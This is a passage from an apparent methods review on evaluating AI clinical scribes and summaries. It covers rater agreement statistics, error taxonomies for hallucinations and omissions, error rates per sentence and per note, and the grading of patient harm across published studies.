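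Researchers who expect skewed scores sometimes choose a different statistic. *IPF-RAG*, a study of AI-written treatment plans for a lung-scarring disease, reports a weighted AC2 of 0.805 between physicians who mostly gave scores between 3 and 5. That choice is defensible, but because the statistics differ, comparing 0.805 with the residents' 0.19 doesn't show that the lung physicians agreed more closely.

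Palm and colleagues compared Suki's AI notes with physicians' notes and measured agreement between raters with rWG. rWG is 1 minus the ratio of the variance of the raters' scores to the variance expected if they chose scores at random, which is 2 on a five-point scale. Two raters who give a note 4 and 5 have a variance of 0.5, so rWG is 0.75, above the 0.7 that the researchers counted as high agreement. Two raters who chose between 4 and 5 at random would therefore always show high agreement. Agreement was high on all criteria in general medicine, orthopaedics, and obstetrics and gynaecology, so the raters' scores were close together, but they may not have ranked the notes alike. In cardiology, agreement was moderate on 6 of the 11 criteria and poor on organization.

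The raters' average rWG on whether a note contained a hallucination was 0.94, but reviewers in Suki's later study could not agree on what counts as a hallucination. *One score, nine dimensions, zero signal*, Suki's page about that study, also reports that a data-formatting bug at first hid the worst disagreement. Different notes and raters may explain part of the difference between the two results, but the choice of statistic can also make similar data show high or low agreement.

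The number of steps on the rating scale also affects agreement. Wang and Yang (2025), in *An evaluation framework for ambient digital scribing tools in clinical applications*, tested their own AI scribe on recordings of 40 real visits. Fox and colleagues report that agreement between the evaluators changed when the researchers converted their five-point ratings to three points. Merging 4 and 5 into one category turns every 4-against-5 disagreement into an agreement, which raises raw agreement. But if most notes then fall into one category, chance agreement also rises, and kappa can go up or down. Evaluators should therefore choose the number of steps before they see the scores.

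### One rater or the average of several

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) suits numerical scores. It is the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between the documents. It has several forms, which can give very different numbers for the same data.

One choice in measuring agreement is whether to count a difference in strictness as disagreement. If rater A gives three notes 3, 4 and 5 and rater B gives them 2, 3 and 4, they rank the notes identically, but B always scores one point lower. The ICC for consistency excludes this constant difference and is 1.00, while the ICC for absolute agreement includes it and is 0.67. Consistency is enough for comparing two systems if the same people rate both. Absolute agreement matters if a note needs a 4 to pass, because A would pass two of the three notes and B only one.

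The other choice is between the reliability of one rater and the reliability of several raters' average score. Averaging cancels out some of each rater's quirks, so the average is more reliable. The Spearman-Brown formula converts one into the other for *k* raters:

averaged ICC = *k* × single ICC / (1 + (*k* − 1) × single ICC)

If one rater's ICC is 0.40, the average of three raters has an ICC of 3 × 0.40 / (1 + 2 × 0.40) = 0.67, even though the individual raters are no more reliable. The higher figure is appropriate for a study that will use the average of three raters, but not for a hospital that will ask one clinician to check each note.

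The ICC of 0.867 for the PDSQI-9, the Wisconsin team's instrument for AI summaries, is an averaged figure for consistency among five raters. The formula, run backwards, gives about 0.57 for one rater. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* also reports Krippendorff's alpha, which describes individual ratings, and the value is 0.575. The same conversion works item by item:

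| Item | Published ICC, five raters averaged | Implied ICC, one rater | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cited | 0.947 | 0.78 | 0.765 |
| Succinct | 0.911 | 0.67 | 0.663 |
| Thorough | 0.793 | 0.43 | 0.421 |
| Organized | 0.792 | 0.43 | 0.400 |
| Accurate | 0.791 | 0.43 | 0.394 |
| Useful | 0.751 | 0.38 | 0.348 |
| Synthesized | 0.611 | 0.24 | 0.308 |
| Comprehensible | 0.500 | 0.17 | 0.146 |

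Physicians agreed best on whether the citations were right and whether the text was repetitive, which they could judge largely by looking at the page. Accuracy matters most for safety, but less than half of the variation in a single physician's accuracy scores came from differences between the summaries. The low figure for "Comprehensible" is again partly due to skewed scores, because nearly all the summaries were easy to read.

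Even these figures probably overstate the agreement raters would reach in a clinic, because the Wisconsin team deliberately included bad summaries, whereas a hospital would mostly see passable ones. The ICC rises when the documents differ more, even if the raters are no more careful. If the variance among summaries equals the variance from rater noise, the single-rater ICC is 0.50; if it is a quarter as large, the ICC is 0.20. The published margins of error are also too narrow. The paper gives a range of 0.790 to 0.793 for the averaged ICC for accuracy, but a more believable 0.724 to 0.845 for Cronbach's alpha, which is mathematically the same quantity when calculated across raters.

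The same caution applies to the prompt-writing contest in Seoul. The organisers reported ICCs from 0.653 for conciseness to 0.887 for clinical validity, both for the average of four raters. The equivalent values for a single rater are 0.32 and 0.66. When the raters scored the records again a month later, their average total scores correlated at 0.776 with the earlier ones.

The PDQI-9's developers reported an ICC of 0.83, with an interval of 0.72 to 0.91, but did not specify in their abstract which form of ICC they used. If 0.83 is the reliability of one rater, it is impressive, but if it is the reliability of the seven programme directors' average score, the figure for one rater is about 0.41. According to Suki, the sample was nine notes from three patients' charts.

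### When raters work without a shared standard

A 2017 study by Walker and colleagues reports the worst published agreement between raters, and Fox and colleagues cite it as evidence against the PDQI-9. The study used 220 notes from a Melbourne emergency department, half of them written with the help of human scribes. An emergency physician and a senior resident or nurse scored almost every note with the PDQI-9. The correlation between the two raters' total scores was 0.07, effectively zero. One note received 18 out of 45 from one rater and 41 from the other.

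The researchers then picked four notes to represent good and poor quality and gave them to all nine raters. The average scores of the four notes did not differ significantly, and no two raters gave the same total for one of them. Some raters were consistently strict and others generous. One rater, who had not been at the consultations, decided that nobody could judge accuracy from the note alone and gave every note a 4 for accuracy.

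Simpler questions improved agreement less than the percentages suggest. The two raters agreed 88% of the time on whether they could manage the patient from the note, and 55% of the time on whether the note contained errors or omissions. But raters considered more than 90% of the notes sufficient to manage the patient, so two raters answering at random at that rate would agree about 86% of the time. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is roughly 0.1 for both questions.

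The Melbourne raters had received no training in the instrument and spent two to four minutes on each note, compared with seven to ten in the developers' study. The developers' raters could also read the patient's whole record, while the Melbourne raters saw only the one consultation. The study gives a fair idea of how raters do when a hospital hands out a rating form without instructions, but it does not prove that trained raters would do as badly.

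Clinicians also disagree about specific passages. Fox and colleagues report on a 2026 study by Bergman and colleagues in which ten clinicians judged whether flagged documentation errors were genuine. Their agreement, measured by AC1, was 0.24. If they answered yes or no, the average pair gave the same answer at most 62% of the time, since AC1 then puts chance agreement at no more than 0.5. Flagged passages are harder to judge than randomly chosen sentences because the obviously correct ones are missing, but they are the passages developers need judged.

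Fox and colleagues concluded that clinicians had no consensus that could serve as ground truth. In their own audit, a physician on the team and an independent clinician checked samples of suspected errors and together rejected only one of 46. Because the two saw different items, we cannot calculate how often they would have agreed with each other. The researchers acknowledge that the reviewers may also have tended to accept whatever the system had flagged.

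### Remedies and what they cost

**Training.** The Wisconsin team had three senior physicians score three example cases, which they used to teach the other raters in a live session. The raters then practised, asked questions and raised disagreements, and scored three more cases independently before the main scoring began. This takes up senior clinicians' time. It also teaches raters to judge summaries as their trainers do, so high agreement afterwards does not show that an untrained doctor would reach the same judgement. The study had no untrained group for comparison, so it can't show how much the training helped. Senior and junior physicians' scores did not differ significantly on 48 summaries, but this compares only the general level of their scores, and two groups can be equally strict overall while disagreeing about which summaries are bad.

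*Rubric vs. numeric rating scale* tested whether describing each score affects agreement between raters, though in dental education rather than clinical documentation. Four evaluators graded root canal treatments by dental students, once with a rubric that described the levels of performance and once with a plain numerical scale. Agreement on the overall score was substantial with the rubric and moderate with the plain scale. For the presentation and content of the students' portfolios, however, agreement was no better than fair with either method. Good descriptions take time to write, and raters may follow them so closely that they ignore a serious problem the descriptions do not mention.

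The Spearman-Brown formula shows how many raters a given reliability requires. The PDSQI-9's accuracy item has a reliability of 0.43 with one rater, so a team would need six physicians per summary to reach 0.80. At about 11 minutes per evaluation, each summary would take more than an hour of physicians' time. Having two people rate a random subset of documents and one person rate the rest takes less time, and agreement on the subset shows how far to trust the single ratings. Averaging several ratings can hide a lone low score. If five raters give a note 5 for accuracy and a sixth gives it 1 because of a wrong dose, the average is 4.3.

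Palm and colleagues suggest adjusting scores for each rater's strictness as an alternative to training raters like their strict cardiologist. The usual method is to subtract each rater's average from their scores. This works if all the raters saw similar documents, but if a rater gave low scores because they got the worst notes, the adjustment makes those notes look better than they are.

**Adjudication.** A third reviewer, usually a senior clinician, settles the disagreements, as in the study by Asgari and colleagues. This adds little work because the adjudicator sees only the disputed items, which would be eight sentences in the example of 100. But the adjudicator never sees the 90 sentences that neither reviewer flagged or those that both flagged, so errors that both missed and false alarms that they shared go uncorrected. The final error log also looks unanimous, although on disputed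 items it contains one person's opinion. Researchers should report the agreement from before adjudication and how often the adjudicator sided with each reviewer. An adjudicator who always sides with the more senior reviewer may be following rank, so the adjudicator should ideally not know who flagged what.

**Majority vote.** A panel of three can do without a senior clinician by accepting an error if at least two of them flag it. This works badly if reviewers miss many errors. If each reviewer independently catches 40% of errors, at least two will catch the same error only 35% of the time, less often than one reviewer alone. Counting every error that anyone flags would catch 78%. If each reviewer catches 80%, a majority catches 90%.

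The majority rule is better at removing false alarms. If three reviewers each wrongly flag 5% of correct sentences, independently of one another, the majority rule wrongly flags about 0.7% and the "anyone" rule about 14%. But the majority can also outvote the only reviewer who knows the answer, such as the one rheumatologist on a panel who recognises that the methotrexate should be weekly. A sensible compromise is to collect every flag and have the whole panel check each one against the source record, instead of counting votes.

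### When both reviewers have a point

Raters sometimes disagree because they need different things from a note, and these remedies treat that disagreement as noise. The Melbourne raters included physicians and nurses because both use the notes. A nurse who phones patients after they go home needs the discharge plan, while the next emergency physician may care more about the examination. If the nurse rates a note 2 for usefulness and the physician rates it 5, the developer can't tell from the average of 3.5 which reader the note fails. Separate averages for nurses and physicians would show this.

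Experts can disagree even about what a summarization task requires. When raters using the PDSQI-9 judged whether a set of notes called for any synthesis, they were unanimous for only 8.5% of 117 summaries. Training the raters until they all agreed would make the data more consistent, but only by imposing one view of what a summary is for.

In other cases, reviewers disagree because they are following different rules. If a note records a penicillin allergy in the history but not in the allergy section, one reviewer may call it an omission and another may count the information as present. Fox and colleagues examined 40 suspected omissions that their two models had rejected and found that 10 were rejected because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note. They also had one model review a sample of the suspected errors under both a strict and a lenient instruction. The strict panel accepted 4.3%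 of the complaints about text under the wrong heading, while the lenient reviewer accepted 88.5% of the same complaints. Adding raters would not narrow this gap. The review standard has to specify where a fact must appear, and a report has to state which rule the reviewers followed.

To tell these cases apart, an evaluator can show both reviewers the same part of the source record and the same written rule, then ask them to judge again. If the disagreement disappears, one of them had missed something or read the rule differently. If it remains and follows specialty, profession or hospital, it probably reflects a real difference in practice, and the evaluator should keep both judgements and report them by group. Developers might then let each clinic choose the level of detail, which they could not do if the judgements had been averaged.

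This tolerance should not extend to facts that raters can check against the record. Two rheumatologists may reasonably differ on whether a note should mention a normal chest examination, but not on whether the doctor said "once a week".

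## Sorting errors into categories

Two reviewers can agree that a line is wrong but put the error in different categories. In the invented ramipril note, the doctor told the patient to stop the drug, but the draft said "continue ramipril". One reviewer might log a hallucination because the transcript contains no instruction to continue, while another might log an omission because the draft leaves out the instruction to stop. A developer who counts errors by category to decide what to fix first would then get a different answer depending on who reviewed the notes. An error taxonomy is meant to prevent this by defining the categories and giving rules for assigning each error to one of them.

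### What makes a taxonomy usable

Each category needs a written definition, preferably with examples of errors that only just belong in it. Together, the categories should cover every error that reviewers find. Few taxonomies do, so a sensible one includes an "other" category with space for a comment, to record errors that fit nowhere else. Categories should not overlap, because a reviewer who could choose either of two will not always choose the same one.

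Error categories often overlap in practice. Pelizzari, Savardi and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence–Mediated Discharge Document for Accessible Health Care (AIM-HEALTH)*, plan to test AI-written, plain-language discharge documents with 200 patients at a hospital in Brescia. Clinicians will log errors as factual errors, omissions, hallucinations, linguistic issues, contradictions with the source documents, presentation errors or formatting errors. "Continue ramipril" would fit three of these categories, since it is factually wrong, has no support in the source and contradicts it. The clinicians will also record a subtype for each error, which may settle some of these cases.

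Another solution is to allow several labels at once. *CuraView* (2026), a system for checking discharge summaries against the patient's record, sorts hallucinations into seven types and can assign more than one to a sentence. This suits sentences with several mistakes, but the total number of labels can then exceed the number of faulty sentences.

Categories are most useful to developers if errors in the same category have the same cause or the same remedy. Omissions often share neither. A fact may be missing from a note because the microphone did not pick it up, the speech recognition garbled it, or the language model left it out. Fox and colleagues cite a study of simulated medication histories in which scribes that received video as well as audio made almost none of the omissions that audio-only scribes made. Changing the prompt could not have given the audio-only scribes the information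 they lacked. If a reviewer notes whether the missing fact appears in the transcript, the developer has a much better idea of where to look for the cause.

### Starting from theory or from the errors

Researchers can build a taxonomy top-down, by choosing the categories before they look at any errors. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), a study of whether medical benchmarks detect hallucinations, took its categories from published accounts of how medical models fail, and a panel of clinicians then revised them. One category is "treatment error", a recommendation that contradicts medical evidence but that the model presents as established knowledge. Several studies can share a top-down taxonomy, and it can include rare, dangerous errors that do not occur in the sample. However, it has no categories for errors that nobody anticipated.

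Researchers can instead build categories inductively, by reading the errors first and grouping similar ones. The categories then fit those errors, but categories built from one product with one note template may not suit another product.

Many teams combine fixed categories with written comments. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, reviewers sorted errors into three fixed classes (inaccuracy, hallucination and clinical omission) and wrote comments, which the researchers later sorted by hand into finer groups. The doctors who annotated notes for Asgari and colleagues also had to explain each classification in their own words. Such comments are easy to collect and let a team re-sort old errors when it changes its categories.

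### Four classes for scribe errors

Several audits of AI scribes use a top-down scheme with four classes: omission, addition, wrong output, and irrelevant or misplaced text. It comes from *Development of a Preliminary Patient Safety Classification System for Generative AI*, which also has categories for errors at the input stage.

Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, applied the four classes to two commercial products. They started with recordings of 11 real outpatient visits, which a senior physician edited into scripts. A researcher playing the patient and a medical resident playing the doctor read each script aloud to a scribe. Two different residents read every script for each product, which produced 44 draft notes. The residents then looked for errors in the drafts, and two reviewers independently assigned each error to a class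 and discussed disagreements until they agreed. They found 127 errors, and 31 of the 44 drafts had at least one.

| Class | Definition, condensed | Example | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | Key information is missing | The ear examination does not record which ear | 55 | 33 |
| Addition | The note contains inappropriate or irrelevant extra information | A drug "to help with flare ups" for a patient who reported no recent ones | 3 | 7 |
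| Wrong output | The content is incorrect | The note links the contrast agent to the wrong test | 4 | 6 |
| Irrelevant or misplaced text | The content is correct but does not suit the clinical context | The note dwells on steroid injections that do not matter | 4 | 15 |

The two products had nearly the same number of errors, 66 and 61, but the mix was significantly different. Product A's errors were overwhelmingly omissions, while a quarter of product B's were irrelevant or misplaced text. A buyer who saw only the totals would miss this difference, and the two developers would need to fix different problems.

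The definitions overlap, though. An addition is "inappropriate or irrelevant" information, so a true but pointless detail could count as an addition or as irrelevant text. An invented fact is both an addition and incorrect. The flare-up example could also be wrong output. Biro and colleagues do not report how often their two reviewers disagreed before the discussion, so readers cannot tell how much this overlap affected the counts.

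The paper that introduced the scheme also reports a scribe simulation with 11 visits and 66 errors, 83% of them omissions. Product A's figures are identical, so the two papers probably describe the same data rather than independent results. The first paper also applied the scheme to a chatbot's answers to 27 patient queries, where 42% of the 45 errors were omissions. The four classes are broad enough to fit very different documents, so they give little detail about any one of them.

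### Four types of hallucination

Asgari and colleagues, who all worked for the scribe company Tortus, needed more detail because they were using the errors to revise their own system. They divided hallucinations into four types, and the ramipril note happens to contain three of them:

- Fabrication is information for which the transcript has no evidence, such as "non-smoker".
- Negation is text that negates a clinically relevant fact, such as "continue ramipril" when the doctor said to stop it.
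- Causality is a cause that the model supplies without explicit support, such as "cough caused by ramipril".
- A contextual hallucination mixes topics that are unrelated in the context. If the note listed the childhood penicillin rash as a symptom of the present illness, it would contain one.

Of the 191 sentences with hallucinations, 82 were fabrications, 56 negations, 33 contextual and 20 causal. The team considered negations the most worrying, because they mostly appeared in the plan and contradicted what the doctor and patient had said. A reader who hasn't heard the consultation can't easily tell which version is true.

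These types are more helpful for choosing a fix than the single label "hallucination". One of the team's prompts forbids the model from linking a cause to a condition unless the physician does, which addresses causality errors but would not prevent a made-up smoking history. The contextual type is the weakest of the four because "mixes topics" could describe several different mistakes.

The same team sorted omissions by subject: current issues, background (past illnesses, medicines, allergies, family and social history), and information and plan. The missing penicillin rash would count as background. A developer can tell from the category which section of the note to work on, but not why the fact is missing.

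### Stanford's 59 codes for patient messages

Errors in replies to patients are more varied than errors in notes. A reply can be medically correct but cold, or it can answer a question the patient did not ask. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Stanford built a taxonomy of errors in AI-drafted replies to messages that patients send through the hospital's secure website. The team combined top-down and inductive construction in four steps.

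1. Physicians and researchers who had studied AI-drafted replies listed the problems they had seen and arranged them in a hierarchy of 6 domains, 27 subdomains and 37 error codes.
2. The team drew 1,000 cases from an archive of 146,681, keeping the proportions of the 11 specialties. Each case consisted of the patient's message, the AI draft and the reply that the clinician finally sent.
3. A language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, went through the 1,000 cases one by one. It labelled errors with the existing codes and proposed a new code when none fitted, which produced 13 proposals.
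4. A board-certified physician reviewed the old and new codes together. The physician merged or removed simple duplicates, and where a code was too broad or a new theme had appeared, the review led to further codes and a reorganisation of the subdomains. This step included coding another 100 messages by hand.

The result has 5 domains, 24 subdomains and 59 codes. The domains are accessibility, bias and stigmatization, clinical reasoning, communication quality and readability, and privacy and security. Codes include "Lack of Empathy", "Incorrect Patient Name in Greeting", "Chart Contamination/Wrong Patient Data" and "Missed Escalation of Care".

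The original 37 codes and the model's 13 proposals add up to only 50, so at least nine of the final codes must have come from the human review. The physician therefore did much more than approve the model's work. The language model contributed by reading 1,000 cases, which would have taken a physician many days.

The method can miss rare errors. An error that affects one draft in a thousand has a 37% chance of not appearing in a sample of 1,000, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some rare but important codes had few or no examples. A model may also fail to propose a code for an error it does not recognise. In a later test, a physician flagged many more breaches of clinic workflow than the models did, and the team points out that staff often know these rules without having written them down. The physicians' first draft and the final review could supply codes for errors the models miss,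 but the 1,000 machine-coded cases probably contributed few.

In the later test, the models also often applied the code "Ambiguous or Conflicting Instructions" to messages that the physician found clear, and the team concluded that the code's definition needed a different threshold. Testing a new taxonomy on fresh documents, with reviewers who did not write it, is a good way to find such problems.

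### What detail buys and what it costs

Fine categories can lead a developer straight to a fault. Fox and colleagues sorted the 618 errors that survived their audit of three commercial scribes into three levels. The top level was the four-class scheme, and the middle level had 13 mechanisms, such as fabrication or wrong timing. The researchers fixed both levels beforehand and built the lowest level inductively. Software converted a description of each finding into an embedding and grouped descriptions that lay close together, and a language model then named each group and placed it in the upper levels. This produced 17 subcategories, which hold 563 of the findings:

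| Subcategory | Findings | Consultations | Place in the upper levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or wrong allergies and medicines | 111 | 33 | Omission |
| Invented name or sex of the patient | 93 | 34 | Addition: fabrication |
| Doctor's stated diagnosis missing | 53 | 22 | Omission |
| "Yesterday" and similar words turned into dates | 44 | 17 | Wrong output: timing |
| Remote consultation written up as a physical examination | 42 | 10 | Addition: examination that did not happen |
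| Planned tests recorded as done | 32 | 11 | Wrong output: plan as fact |
| Invented or reversed details of symptoms | 28 | 12 | Addition: fabrication |
| Distorted diabetes results | 21 | 4 | Wrong output: value |
| Invented year for a vague date | 21 | 2 | Wrong output: timing |
| Advice or negative answers that nobody gave | 20 | 8 | Addition: fabrication |
| Illness assigned to the wrong relative | 18 | 1 | Wrong output: attribution |
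| Missing advice about time off work | 16 | 8 | Omission |
| False denials of swelling or redness | 16 | 4 | Wrong output: negation |
| Options recorded as prescriptions or orders | 14 | 4 | Wrong output: plan as fact |
| Unmeasured or corrupted values among the vital signs | 13 | 4 | Addition: examination that did not happen |
| Retracted device recorded as applied | 11 | 1 | None |
| Urgent warning reduced to routine follow-up | 10 | 4 | Wrong output: negation |

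All 53 findings of a missing diagnosis came from one product, which left out the doctor's impression in both of its note templates. Labeling them only as omissions would have hidden this cause. The developer could probably fix most of them by adding a heading for the impression. The 93 invented names and sexes arose because the scribes had no patient record and filled in these details instead of leaving them blank.

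Finer categories leave fewer errors in each. Biro's 127 errors, spread over Stanford's 59 codes, would average about two per code, and a fall from two errors to one after a change of prompt would not show that the change had helped. Fox's table has the same problem, since all 18 findings about the wrong relative came from a single consultation. Several of them may describe the same mistake, because the audit searched each note 12 times and did not merge duplicates.

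Fine categories also reduce consistency. If each code belongs to only one domain, two reviewers who choose the same code also choose the same domain, so their raw agreement on codes can't be higher than on domains. In the Stanford team's test, a model's labels exactly matched a physician's for 45% of messages at the domain level and 33% at the code level.

Categories that software finds in the data are also unstable, because they depend on the settings used. When Fox and colleagues repeated the grouping with different random starting points, they got 17, 20 and 21 groups with broadly similar boundaries. Across 24 combinations of settings, they got between 17 and 54. The version they kept had one large group of allergy and medication errors, which the other 23 split into smaller groups.

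That group also shows that labels can mislead. It is filed under omission, but only 18 of its 111 findings came from the search for omissions, and 20 came from the search for fabrications. In one case, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible and the scribe recorded an aspirin allergy, which could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin from a patient with a suspected heart attack. In another, the scribe recorded Cetraben, a skin cream, as cetirizine, an antihistamine tablet. The software had evidently grouped these errors by subject. If a developer trusted the label and told the model to include every allergy, that would not stop it from inventing one.

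The rule for placing a group was meant to prevent this. A group would go under a mechanism if at least 60% of its findings already had that mechanism. No group reached 60%, so a single answer from the language model decided every placement.

A taxonomy with broad and specific levels gives developers most of the benefit with fewer drawbacks. Reviewers record the most specific code they are sure of. The team then reports error rates for the broad categories, which contain more errors each, and uses the specific codes to look for possible causes.

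### Hard cases

The published definitions lead to different labels for "continue ramipril":

| Scheme | Label |
|---|---|
| Emergency department summaries | Inaccuracy |
| Biro and colleagues | Wrong output |
| Asgari and colleagues | Negation |
| Fox and colleagues | Wrong output: negation |
| Pelizzari and colleagues | Factual error, hallucination or contradiction |
| Chen and colleagues, if the line were in a reply to the patient | Probably the clinical reasoning domain |
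| Liu | Internal inconsistency, since the note also blames ramipril for the cough |

These labels are all reasonable, but a team that switched schemes halfway through a project could not compare its earlier and later figures.

Errors that reverse a finding can be hard to classify and count. In one of Fox's cases, the patient reported inflamed knees and the doctor found swelling and redness, but the note recorded that the patient denied both. Under the four-class scheme, this is wrong output. A reviewer working sentence by sentence could instead log it as two errors, an addition (the false denial) and an omission (the missing swelling). A separate category for reversals avoids this double counting. *A multi-agent large language model (LLM) platform for structured medical anamnesis*, a study of AI-written patient histories, calls them polarity errors and separates them from omissions and unsupported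 additions. To estimate how many separate errors they had found, Fox and colleagues grouped findings together if one correction to the note would resolve them all.

Even a category for reversals can be too broad. In one error that Fox's scheme also classifies as negation, the doctor described sudden weight gain as a reason to seek urgent help, but the note made it a matter for a routine appointment. The note gets the urgency wrong without denying anything the doctor said, so a check for missing or added "not"s wouldn't find it.

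In another case, a patient reported having taken their own temperature at home, and the scribe entered it among the vital signs as if someone had measured it during the visit. The scribe also changed the number from 37°C to an implausible 13.7°C. A software range check could catch the wrong number, but it would pass 37°C, which would still mislead the next doctor about who took the reading. The misplaced reading is also hard to classify. A reviewer could call it misplaced text, because the temperature belongs in the patient's history, but Fox and colleagues file such cases under addition, because the note records a measurement that did not take place. Either choice works if the category definitions specify in advance where such cases go.

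Fox and colleagues could not categorize the last case. A doctor proposed a thumb spica, a splint that holds the thumb and wrist still, and immediately took it back: "sorry yeah not a thumb spica we're gonna brace your arm". Two of the three scribes recorded the thumb spica as applied. They treated a withdrawn remark as the final decision, which Fox and colleagues argue is neither an invention, since the doctor did mention the device, nor a simple negation error.

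The case is less unusual than it sounds. It is plainly wrong output under Biro's broad definition, and it resembles Fox's category of plans written up as done. The evidence for a new category is also weak. All 11 findings come from one consultation and amount to about two distinct errors, and the decision that no existing category fitted came from a single language model answer that no human reviewed.

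But the remedy suggests that withdrawn remarks deserve their own category. If a developer told the model never to record a plan as completed, the note might say that a thumb spica was planned, which is still false. The model has to follow spoken corrections, and a developer could test this with transcripts in which a doctor changes their mind about a drug, a dose or a referral. Doctors correct themselves often enough to make this test worthwhile, even if the audit found only one example.

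### What general schemes leave out

Scribe taxonomies compare a note with a consultation. If the doctor prescribes the wrong dose and the note records it faithfully, the four-class scheme counts no error. That is right for a visit note, which should record what the doctor decided, but it would be a serious gap when evaluating a reply that a model writes itself. A scheme for such replies needs a category like "treatment error" in *When Rubrics Fail*. Scribe schemes also have no obvious place for a greeting with the wrong name or a lack of empathy, so the Stanford team needed its own codes.

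*LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients* concerns plain-language versions of the treatment recommendations that a panel of cancer specialists makes based on a tumour's genetics. Patients need explanations that the original recommendations do not contain, so a scheme that treats every addition as a hallucination would penalise the model for including them. The paper instead sorts errors into factual errors, omissions, noise and language errors, and records the scope and severity of each.

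Scribe schemes also fit Liu's teaching cases for speech-language pathology poorly. In the four-class scheme, a therapy goal that does not match the pupil's disorder and one that is wrong for the pupil's age would probably both count as wrong output. Liu's separate categories, disorder-goal misalignment and developmental inappropriateness, are more useful because the two errors are likely to have different causes. A developer might respond to a mismatched goal by tightening the prompt's rule about matching goals to disorders, and to a goal that is wrong for the pupil's age by checking whether the software retrieved the right research on child development.

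Even a scheme made for one field can have gaps. In 23 of Liu's 35 cases, the session notes did not state which numbered goal they addressed. This minor fault, the most common one the scoring model found, fits the category of documentation standards. A pronunciation test given to a pupil whose difficulty was the social use of language would be harder to place, because the category for mismatches covers goals, not tests, and "internal inconsistency" fits only loosely. Liu's five categories also have no obvious place for a plain error of fact, such as a test score converted to the wrong percentile.

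## Counting errors and grading their harm

The ramipril note has five sentences, and two of them contain a clear hallucination: "non-smoker" and the plan to continue the tablet. An evaluator could report that 40% of the sentences contain a hallucination, that the note contains two hallucinations, or that 100% of notes in this sample of one contain at least one. A reviewer who also objects to "cough caused by ramipril", because nobody said it, would report 60% of sentences and three hallucinations. Each figure is correct for the method used, so to interpret an error rate, a reader needs to know the unit counted, the denominator and the review standard.

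### Rates per sentence and per note

Asgari and colleagues ran 18 experiments of 25 notes each, mostly on recorded mock consultations in British general practice. Fifty doctors checked the 450 notes.

| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences with an error | 191 | 1,712 |
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Rate per sentence | 1.47% | 3.45% |
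| Average per note | 0.42 | 3.8 |
| Errors graded major | 84 (44%) | 286 (17%) |
| Major errors per sentence checked | 0.65% | 0.58% |
| Average major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

Even at a hallucination rate of 1.47%, a doctor who signed 20 such notes a day would encounter about eight hallucinated sentences. The notes would also omit about 76 sentences' worth of relevant conversation.

The two rates also have different denominators. The hallucination rate is per note sentence and the omission rate is per transcript sentence, and an average note has 29 sentences while an average transcript has 110. Omissions are a little more than twice as common as hallucinations per sentence, but nine times as common per note. Major hallucinations are slightly more common than major omissions per sentence, but major omissions are more than three times as common per note. Transcripts contain greetings,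 repetition and half-finished remarks that no note should include, so dividing by every transcript sentence makes the omission rate look low.

*Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms* (Anderson, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by dividing by the key clinical elements of each simulated visit. On average, five scribes omitted or misrecorded 26.3% of these elements. Comparing that figure with Asgari's 3.45% would not show which scribes were worse. The study also reports an average of 16.4 errors per case, with an interval of 9.0 to 11.0. The interval does not contain the average, so one of these figures is probably a misprint.

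An average per note also doesn't show how many notes contain an error. From the total alone, the 191 hallucinated sentences in Asgari's study could be in 191 notes (42%) or far fewer. One experiment, in which the model extracted a list of facts before writing, produced 54 of them in 25 notes. The overall rates combine that failed version with much better ones, so they don't describe any particular product.

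Before checking notes, the doctors had individual tuition or a short online course, and later recruits had to pass a questionnaire. The doctors earned £5 per note, and two of them checked each one. The software highlighted the closest matching sentence in the other document. This saves time, but the closest match for "continue ramipril" is the instruction to stop it, and a hurried reviewer who saw that sentence highlighted might accept the line.

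The researchers worked for Tortus, a scribe company. Having 50 recruited doctors do the first review probably limited the company's influence on the counts, but its senior clinicians settled the disagreements, and two of the researchers reviewed all the annotations and scored the harm.

### Grading harm

The doctors graded an error as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management when left uncorrected, and as minor otherwise. Hallucinations were more likely than omissions to be major (44% against 17%), but omissions were so much more common that they made up 77% of all major errors.

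*Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* found the same pattern in seven commercial products. Four doctors rated each error from 1 ("not relevant") to 5 ("fatal"). The average rating was 4 or more for 18.8% of hallucinations and 5.3% of omissions, yet omissions made up 60% of the errors at that level. Doctors therefore have more reason to worry about any one hallucination than any one omission, but developers who want to prevent the most harm can't ignore omissions.

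Asgari and colleagues then graded the major errors more finely, with harm classes based on safety standards for medical devices. For a single patient, the classes are:

- minor: a slight injury with quick recovery, or inconvenience
- significant: a slight injury without quick recovery
- considerable: a severe injury with quick recovery
- major: death or permanent, life-changing incapacity

Harm to several patients is graded one class higher than the same harm to one patient, so several deaths are "catastrophic". One reversed drug instruction in a note harms one patient, but a model that tends to reverse instructions will do it again in other clinics. Graders therefore need to know whether to grade the individual error or the fault in the system, a question the device standards did not have to answer for notes.

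The team combined the harm class with the likelihood of the error, graded in five bands from under 1% of notes to over 90%. The likelihoods are rough because each experiment had 25 notes. One affected note is 4% of the sample, so any error that occurs in an experiment falls above the lowest band. An error that affects 5% of notes has a 28% chance of not appearing in a sample of 25.

Some evaluators add the grades together to compare products. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* calculates two such totals. The linear total adds up the severity ratings, so three negligible errors (rated 2 each, 6 in total) count for more than one fatal error (rated 5). The exponential total scores each error as e^w − e, where w is its average rating. A negligible error then scores 4.67 and a fatal one 146, so one fatal error counts as much as about 31 negligible ones. This reflects clinical priorities better,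 but nothing in the data shows that 31 is the right number, and a different formula could change the order of the products.

### Grading by a written rule

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), the companion paper to the audit of three commercial scribes, tested how consistent severity grades are. Two successive versions of one company's language model graded the importance of the same 171 details as critical, supporting or peripheral. They agreed on 66% of the details, but kappa was only 0.18. One version graded 52 details as supporting, and the other graded 37 of those as critical.

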